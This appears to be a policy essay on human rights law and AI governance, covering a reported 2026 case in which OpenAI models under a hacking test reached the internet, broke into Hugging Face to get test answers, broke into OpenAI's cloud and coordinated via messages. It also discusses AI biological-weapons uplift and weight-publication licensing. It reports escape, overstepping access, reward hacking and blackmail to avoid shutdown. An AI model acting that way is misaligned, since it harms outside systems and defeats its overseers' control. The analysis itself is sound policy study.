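OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

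On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents (AI systems working through tasks on their own) joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided to let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their surroundings.

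The models clearly acted against their operators' intentions, which meets one half of the definition of loss of control. They less clearly met the other half, that the operators cannot reliably stop the system. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. But OpenAI had let the testing continue for weeks after its staff noticed the behaviour, so its control was hardly reliable. The problem was not limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

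The official responses came mostly from American states. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, they also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop the tests until it could show that it could control them. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer-protection laws. California's attorney general issued a subpoena and, in November, sued. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

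### What Volker Türk asked for

At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still warning mainly about inequality, bias and real-world harm rather than loss of control (Sharma, 2026, *UN rights chief*).

The emphasis had changed by 7 September, when Türk, opening the Human Rights Council's session, sided with people in the industry who fear that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. He called an AI system "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test environment or resorts to blackmail to avoid being switched off. He named no company, as Gizmodo notes, although Stanciuc reports that he did. According to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, an OHCHR spokeswoman explicitly linked the warning to the Hugging Face incident, which she cited as a sign that frontier AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. She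 said failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions.

Türk wanted "cast iron guarantees" of AI's safety and security. At a minimum, according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should agree on red lines (limits on what AI may do or be used for, whatever the benefit). Türk also asked for independent verification and much closer cooperation on security between companies. Including the supply chain is practical because very few countries host a frontier developer, but several others have bargaining power because they make the chips or the machines that produce them.

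Türk still raises the older concerns. In the UN's transcript of his speech, he goes on to discuss AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, having earlier backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement.

Türk followed with an open letter to governments and AI developers on 14 September. Global Issues reports that he asked host countries to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence. He wrote that the few states with leading developers have a "particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly and to hold them accountable. He identified the United States and China as the countries at the forefront and asked them to align their rules so that competition does not weaken both. He listed the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security as under threat, and said that effects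 on human rights should be the main measure of AI's risks.

Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for outside evaluation of models, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it. Türk, the UN's human rights chief, welcomed the essay but insisted that governments must regulate as well, because no company should decide alone which risks the world has to accept. He and the heads of several frontier companies were asking for much the same thing on outside evaluation. They differed mainly over who has the authority to decide, a question that human rights law addresses more than it does engineering.

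Türk returned to the subject on 19 November at the RightsX summit in Geneva, where he called AI governance almost mediaeval, with power in the hands of a few tech barons (Kitson (2026), in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*). Ayobami (2026), in *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*, reports that Türk complained that a few men still hold a large share of the data, infrastructure and computing power behind AI.

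### A deadline at the end of 2026

Before Türk asked for red lines, more than 200 public figures had published a Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly began its session. They included 10 Nobel laureates, as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" (quoted in CoinGeek). They also wanted an independent body to enforce it.

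No such agreement existed when Türk spoke in September, and governments have not come close to one since. The Human Rights Council's resolution 63/15 sets no limit on model capabilities, and the Russian text that split the General Assembly in November was much milder than a red line. The United States had already disengaged from the Council. With less than a month left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

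The 2025 appeal was more ambitious than Türk's. Its signatories wanted one binding agreement with a deadline. Türk set no deadline, and much of the September letter concerns steps that a single government could take at home, such as requiring incident reports. Those steps are less impressive than a global ban, but governments can take them without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

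"Red line" also has two meanings here. According to ReliefWeb, UN human rights experts earlier asked states to set red lines on AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and gave remote real-time face recognition as an example. Like those red lines, the EU AI Act's original bans cover things that people do to other people with AI. Türk's speech concerned AI that is dangerous because of what it can do by itself, even if its owners mean well. Human rights lawyers are much less familiar with this kind of danger.

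### Before the escape: testing and containment

The right to life gives a government good reason to require frontier developers to test their models. But OpenAI's models escaped while it was testing them, so a duty to test would not have prevented the incident. Such a duty might have made an escape more likely if it led to more tests in badly secured environments. OpenAI also needed to be under a duty to contain the models it was testing.

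Human rights due diligence would have helped with this, if OpenAI had applied it to the test. An assessor would have identified the owners of outside systems, and everyone whose data they hold, as people who might suffer if the models got out. Due diligence is also meant to continue after the first assessment, so the unauthorised internet use in the spring should have led to a new one. A company that had decided in advance to stop at the first sign of such use would have stopped weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

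It is harder to say that the American government failed in a duty, because the clearest warnings were inside OpenAI. Officials could fairly have said in June that they did not know about these warnings, but not after July. A government that still collects no reports of escapes is choosing not to know about them. This seems the best human rights argument for compulsory incident reporting, because a state can hardly protect people from dangers that only the company knows about.

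The Council of Europe's AI treaty would have added little even if it had been in force, because it largely exempts research on unreleased systems like the prototype. It would have applied only if lawyers had successfully argued that a test of hacking ability threatens people's rights and so falls outside the exemption.

### During the escape: who must act

Once the models were outside the sandbox, only people at the affected companies could stop them. The state's duty to protect life requires only steps within its powers, and American officials had few relevant powers. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does not require a kill switch.

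International bodies work too slowly to help during an attack that takes hours. Even a request for interim measures needs a pending complaint, and the attack would be over before anyone had drafted one. So a state has to prepare nearly everything beforehand. The duty to protect supports this preparation but does not specify the measures needed, which include an official with the legal power to order a shutdown, a way to reach the company at any hour, and technical staff who can tell whether the shutdown has worked.

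Human rights law is more useful for limiting the emergency power itself. Suppose a government orders a company to switch off a model with 50 million users because copies of it are attacking hospitals. Protecting patients is a legitimate aim, but some of those users depend on the model for their work or to communicate with their doctor, and a less scrupulous government could use the same power to shut down a popular model before an election. The three-part test would require a published law that says who may give the order and on what grounds, and an order no wider than the danger justifies. A court could check both requirements, and anyone drafting a kill-switch law should want to include them.

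### Afterwards: who has a remedy

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles people whose rights have been violated to an effective remedy. The main victim here was a company, and the UN Human Rights Committee hears complaints only from individuals. People whose personal data the agents read might have a privacy claim, but it was unclear in July whether the intruder had taken any customer or partner data. OpenAI later reported that its agents had accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. An American user could not complain to the Committee, because the United States does not accept its complaints procedure.

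A foreign victim would do no better against the host state. Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The website's owner could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights against Germany, but would have to show that German authorities had failed to do something within their power. The owner could not rely on the Convention against the United States, which hosts OpenAI, because the United States is not a party to it.

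The UN Guiding Principles set a higher standard for OpenAI, which by its own account did a fair amount to repair the damage. It helped Hugging Face investigate, notified the owners of other affected services and tightened its test environment, even though this slowed its research somewhat. These were mostly its own decisions, and another company could have done less without breaching a treaty.

Human rights standards would have made the most difference to the investigation. OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The Human Rights Committee expects an independent,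 prompt and thorough investigation when someone may have been killed unlawfully. An inquiry would not meet that standard if the organisation under investigation set its scope.

Nobody died in July, so the standard did not apply. It would still be a good model for inquiries into serious escapes, and a regulator would need the power to compel access. Domestic law gives the attorneys general some of that power through subpoenas.

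### California's law did not cover the escape

California adopted SB 53 in 2025 to address dangers of this kind. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, the law firm O’Melveny notes.

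New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither law is based on a human rights treaty. Both require companies to produce a document and meet a deadline, and both impose fines for violations, which gives compliance staff much more specific direction than the right to life does.

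Yet OpenAI did not have to report the July escape under SB 53. The law treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators had deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. New York's shorter deadline will help only if its definition of an incident covers escapes that hurt nobody.

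A legislator who started from the right to life would probably have written a different rule. The right covers foreseeable threats as well as actual deaths. It therefore makes little sense to wait for an injury before investigating, when an escape that injures no one already gives regulators a very useful warning.

Still, one does not need human rights law to see this. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for practical reasons, and OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July incident. Critics had called the risks behind that bill "science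 fiction", and the digital rights group Access Now similarly dismissed existential risk in 2024. The escape makes that dismissal look rash, although it injured nobody and does not prove that AI could end humanity.

### What a regulator would still need

The treaties set no capability threshold, and it is hard to derive one from Türk's two examples. Whether a model escapes depends on the quality of the test environment as well as on the model, and a regulator would learn that the model was "too powerful" only after it had escaped. Gizmodo thinks the remark about blackmail refers to research that Anthropic published in 2025. The company tested 16 models, several of them already in public use, in invented scenarios. Read literally, Türk's criterion would have taken popular products off the market because of what they did in an experiment. A workable threshold would be based on dangerous abilities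 measured in advance, with a required standard of containment for each level.

A containment standard also needs a numerical limit on the risk of escape. If each run of a hacking test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an escape, a developer that carries out 2,000 runs has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one. If the chance per run is one in a million, the figure falls to 0.2 per cent. A duty to take "reasonable measures" does not specify which of these risk levels a regulator should demand. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but in the 2026 escape they were not, because the agents left messages for one another.

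Someone then has to check whether the developer meets the standard. UN special rapporteurs have no right to enter a company's premises or examine its models, and SB 53 does not require outside audits.

Defenders of the human rights approach can reply, as with the AI Act, that treaties establish the duty and leave the technical rules to specialist regulators. This is a good reply for thresholds, containment and access, because a parliament could give an agency a mandate and powers, and the agency could hire engineers to set the numbers.

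The reply is weaker for verification between rival states. If American developers are to slow down or spend heavily on containment, Washington will want to know that Chinese developers are doing the same, and Beijing will want the same assurance about American developers. No domestic regulator can inspect both countries' developers. Human rights law has one precedent for international inspection, an optional protocol to the torture convention, under which a UN committee visits prisons and other places of detention. But it covers only states that have joined, and neither the United States nor China has. Copies of a model are also harder to find than prisons. The two governments would have to negotiate a system of checks themselves, probably with more help from arms control experts than from human rights lawyers.

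### How much of this is already law?

Türk's demands range from restatements of existing duties to proposals for new law.

| Demand | Basis in human rights law | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence by companies | Duty to protect; Guiding Principles | Making it compulsory for frontier developers |
| Reports of serious incidents | Duty to act on foreseeable threats | Which incidents, to whom and how soon |
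| Duties of host states | Duty to regulate companies, including for some harm abroad | A special responsibility for a handful of states |
| Independent verification | Duty to supervise dangerous activities | Outside checks on models, and any checks between states |
| Red lines on capabilities | Very little | The limits themselves |
| "Cast iron guarantees" | None | A promised result |

The last two rows go well beyond the treaties, which require states to make reasonable efforts to protect life. Human rights courts do not hold a government responsible merely because its precautions failed. The phrase "cast iron" was probably meant as rhetoric, but a government that took it literally might have to forbid advanced models altogether, because no engineer could honestly guarantee that one will never escape. A standard of reasonable care would let the government license the industry instead.

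Capability limits might one day become part of a state's duty to protect. If scientists agreed that models above some measured level of capability could not be contained, a state that allowed them would be ignoring a foreseeable threat, and a court could rule so without a new treaty. Scientists have not agreed on this yet, so for now a red line of this kind has to come from a political decision.

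Türk is entitled to ask for a limit on AI capabilities, since the High Commissioner's job includes arguing for better protection as well as describing existing law. A government that objects can truthfully say that it never agreed to such a limit. But if it has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as the United States has, it has already agreed to supervise dangerous companies.

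## Weapons uplift: AI help with biological weapons

With biological weapons, the concern is a person who wants to cause harm and uses an AI model to learn how, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to break into Hugging Face. The government is two steps away from the harm, since a company supplies the model and a private user misuses it. Human rights support restrictions but also weigh against them, because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful for developing vaccines.

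*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but also to a more dangerous virus.

### How much AI helps

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks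 in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. After pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

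This result is reassuring about the models in the trial but is much weaker evidence about those on sale now. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and users' skill with them keep improving. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not require.

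Developers now classify their models more cautiously than the trial alone would suggest. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons (Anthropic, 2026). The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company applies CB-1 even to its small model, Haiku 5.5. It does so as a precaution, because it admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold.

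OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in July 2025, when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability and to switch on the matching safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the judgement but asks what score would have changed it. That is a fair question for a company, and a court would ask it of a government that based a law on the same threshold.

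### What states must already do about these weapons

The right to life applies more directly to biological weapons than to loss of control. In General comment No. 36, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to "take all necessary measures" to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors (paragraph reproduced in IALANA, 2019). This duty is stricter than the Committee's general rule on foreseeable threats, which requires only reasonable measures. The paragraph singles out nuclear weapons, but InDepthNews notes that a footnote cites the Biological Weapons Convention among the relevant treaties.

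A government could make two arguments against this duty. First, the Committee adds that states must act "in accordance with their international obligations", which could mean that they owe only what the weapons treaties already require. Second, the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that several nuclear-armed states considered such weapons outside the scope of the Covenant. This second argument is weaker for biological weapons, because nearly every state has renounced them.

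Although an AI model is not a weapon, it seems reasonable to extend the duty in the Committee's paragraph on weapons to models, because a state can hardly keep a weapon out of private hands if it ignores where people get the expertise to make one. The Committee does not specify how much a model must help someone make a weapon before the state has to act.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is more detailed. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its territory, including by private persons. But the Convention has no inspectors. Governments negotiated a verification protocol for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons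 programme while it was a party to the Convention.

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, mainly because of fears about terrorists. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export. The resolution defines these materials to include technology on national control lists, so a government could extend these duties to dangerous AI models by adding them to its list.

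| | Whom it binds | Duty concerning private persons | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to life, as General comment No. 36 interprets it | Parties to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights; not China | Take all necessary measures to keep the weapons from them | State reports to the Committee; individual complaints where the state allows them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly 190 parties, including the United States and China | Prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on the state's territory | Annual declarations, which many states do not submit; complaints to the Security Council |
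| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Pass and enforce laws; secure materials; control exports | A committee reviews national reports but cannot inspect |

Governments' existing consent to human rights law gives it little advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention, which has more parties than either Covenant, including both leading AI powers. Consent is a stronger advantage over resolution 1540, which the 15 members of the UN Security Council adopted on behalf of all other states.

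Some prominent supporters of human rights also seem to regard biological weapons as a separate subject. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) lists biological risks from AI under "peace and security" and puts human rights under another heading. One of its signatories is Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

### The rights to share information and to benefit from science

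The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds. In General comment No. 34, the Human Rights Committee requires a state that restricts this freedom to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and to choose the least intrusive measure that works. It also says that secrecy and security laws should not generally cover information about scientific progress. The Committee therefore requires states to take "all necessary measures" against biological weapons, but also to justify closely any restriction on information that might help someone make them.

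The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adds a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and a duty to respect the freedom that research needs. Its expert committee demands strict justification for limits on the content of research, but also supports precaution when research could do grave and irreversible harm.

The Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar tension. Article X gives its parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and developing countries have long wanted that right put into practice. They would probably respond to a proposal to restrict AI models in biology with the same demand.

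Companies already restrict this information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they had stopped too many harmless requests. It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The three-part test did not apply directly to the original filter because a company had imposed it. Scientists could have challenged a law imposing the same filter as overbroad, but they had to wait for Anthropic to loosen this one.

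The computer scientist John Thickstun told Ortutay that AI companies are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Legislation would provide some of that oversight, but it would also make the restriction subject to human rights law.

### A licence to publish model weights

Suppose a country requires a licence to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological capability. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests and ban users. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies.

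In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing research on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could demand a licence.

Publishing a paper is clearly expression, but it is less certain that publishing a model's weights is. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as an argument, and most people download them to run the model. However, researchers study weights to find out how models work, and the Covenant covers information of all kinds. In Junger v. Daley (2000), an American appeals court held that the US Constitution's protection of speech extends to software source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001,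 another American court accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech, but allowed a ban because of what the software did.

That second approach seems right for weights as well. A court could treat their publication as expression and then consider the model's abilities when it decides how far the state may restrict it. Under the Covenant, the classification therefore matters less than it first appears. It could matter much more in Latin America, where most countries have joined the American Convention on Human Rights. The Convention forbids prior censorship of expression, with a narrow exception for protecting children at public entertainments. If publishing weights is expression, a court there might strike down the licence however strong the evidence was.

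**Is it set out in law?** A rule about models that "could assist" with biological weapons would probably be too vague, since almost any model that can explain school biology could assist a little. A better law would specify the test, the comparison and the threshold. For example, it could require a licence if a model without its safeguards at least doubles novices' success rate on harmless laboratory tasks, compared with using the internet alone. The regulator would have to decide within 60 days and give written reasons that a court could review. It might need to keep some test material secret, but the judges would have to see it. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case largely because it refused to show the court its model.

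The requirement of a legitimate aim is easy to meet here because the Covenant expressly allows restrictions on expression to protect national security, public order, public health and the rights of others.

To show that a restriction is necessary and proportionate, the state would have to show how much the model adds to the danger. A ratio such as 1.4 is not enough. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to start an epidemic, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, it adds 400 expected deaths a year. If only ten people a year try, it adds four. An extra 400 deaths a year would justify a fairly heavy burden on publishers, while four would justify a much lighter one. Nobody knows the real number of attempts, and the trial's ratio is for single laboratory tasks,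 not whole attacks.

The state also has to compare the model with those people can already download. If developers abroad have published weights with similar abilities, refusing a licence at home protects hardly anyone. The regulator would therefore have to test whether a new model gives more help than the best published models, as well as more than the internet, and relax its requirements when published models become as capable.

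Some measures are less intrusive. A developer could remove the most dangerous biology from the training data before it publishes the weights. A government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which restricts no expression. Researchers could also use a hosted model after an identity check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which biomedical research organisations can apply for access to a version with looser safeguards. But hosted access is only a partial substitute for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient data abroad or a laboratory with a poor internet connection, because both need a model they can run themselves.

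On the public evidence, a state would probably lose a challenge if it refused a licence for a model no better than those in the 2025 trial. It would have a reasonable case for temporarily refusing one for a model like Opus 5.5, because the developer treats that model as able to give significant help and publication is irreversible. To justify a permanent refusal, the state would need results from new trials of current models, with participants who know how to use them.

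Such evidence is hard to gather. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs at least 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as took part in 2025, and a regulator could not finish the trial in 60 days. Quicker automated tests exist, but Hong and colleagues found that strong scores on them may overstate how much a model helps novices in practice. A regulator would have to combine quick tests with occasional large trials, and judges would have to accept some uncertainty.

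### Does human rights law get in the way?

People who worry most about biological weapons have some reason to see rights as an obstacle. The demand for a direct and immediate connection between expression and harm suits a speech that might start a riot much better than a file that someone might misuse years later. Litigation also favours the publisher in one respect, because if a judge suspends the licensing rule for a week, the developer can publish the weights, and a later ruling for the government cannot undo the release. A licensing law should therefore keep publication on hold during an appeal and require the court to decide quickly.

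The opposite view is that human rights law improves controls by requiring evidence and narrow drafting. American export policy shows why this could help. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped its limits on the two models at the end of June after reviewing national security concerns. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had not learned why the government imposed them. The government may have had a good reason, possibly unrelated to biology. But when it doesn't state its reasons, courts cannot assess whether a restriction is justified, and other developers cannot tell what to fix.

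The second view is more convincing for a licence as narrow as the one in the example. The main difficulty with such a licence is the shortage of evidence about current models, and even a government that ignored human rights would need that evidence to avoid blocking useful medicine or missing a dangerous model. Human rights law would be an obstacle to a broader policy, such as a ban on publishing any advanced model until its developer proves it safe. Whether that is a fault in the law depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, since someone who thinks it likely enough will want the ban without waiting for proof of danger.

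### The work left to arms control and export law

Biologists and security specialists would have to list the abilities that should trigger a licence, because the list cannot be derived from human rights law. Governments would have to agree on that list if they wanted the same rule to apply to a model in the United States and China. A national licence has little effect if a developer in another country can publish a similar model the next day.

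Export law is the obvious tool for this, but most export control systems exempt information that is already public. A company may therefore need a licence to send a file to one laboratory abroad, but not to publish the same file online. The US government's January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of advanced models did not cover published weights, and the government abandoned the rule four months later.

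Governments could close the gap by adding the same category of unpublished weights to their control lists and treating publication as an export. Resolution 1540 already obliges them to control listed technology, so they could begin without a new treaty. They would still have to find out whether other governments were enforcing the rule. This would be hard, because a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a laboratory, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still have no agreed way to verify what happens in one another's laboratories fifty years after it entered into force.
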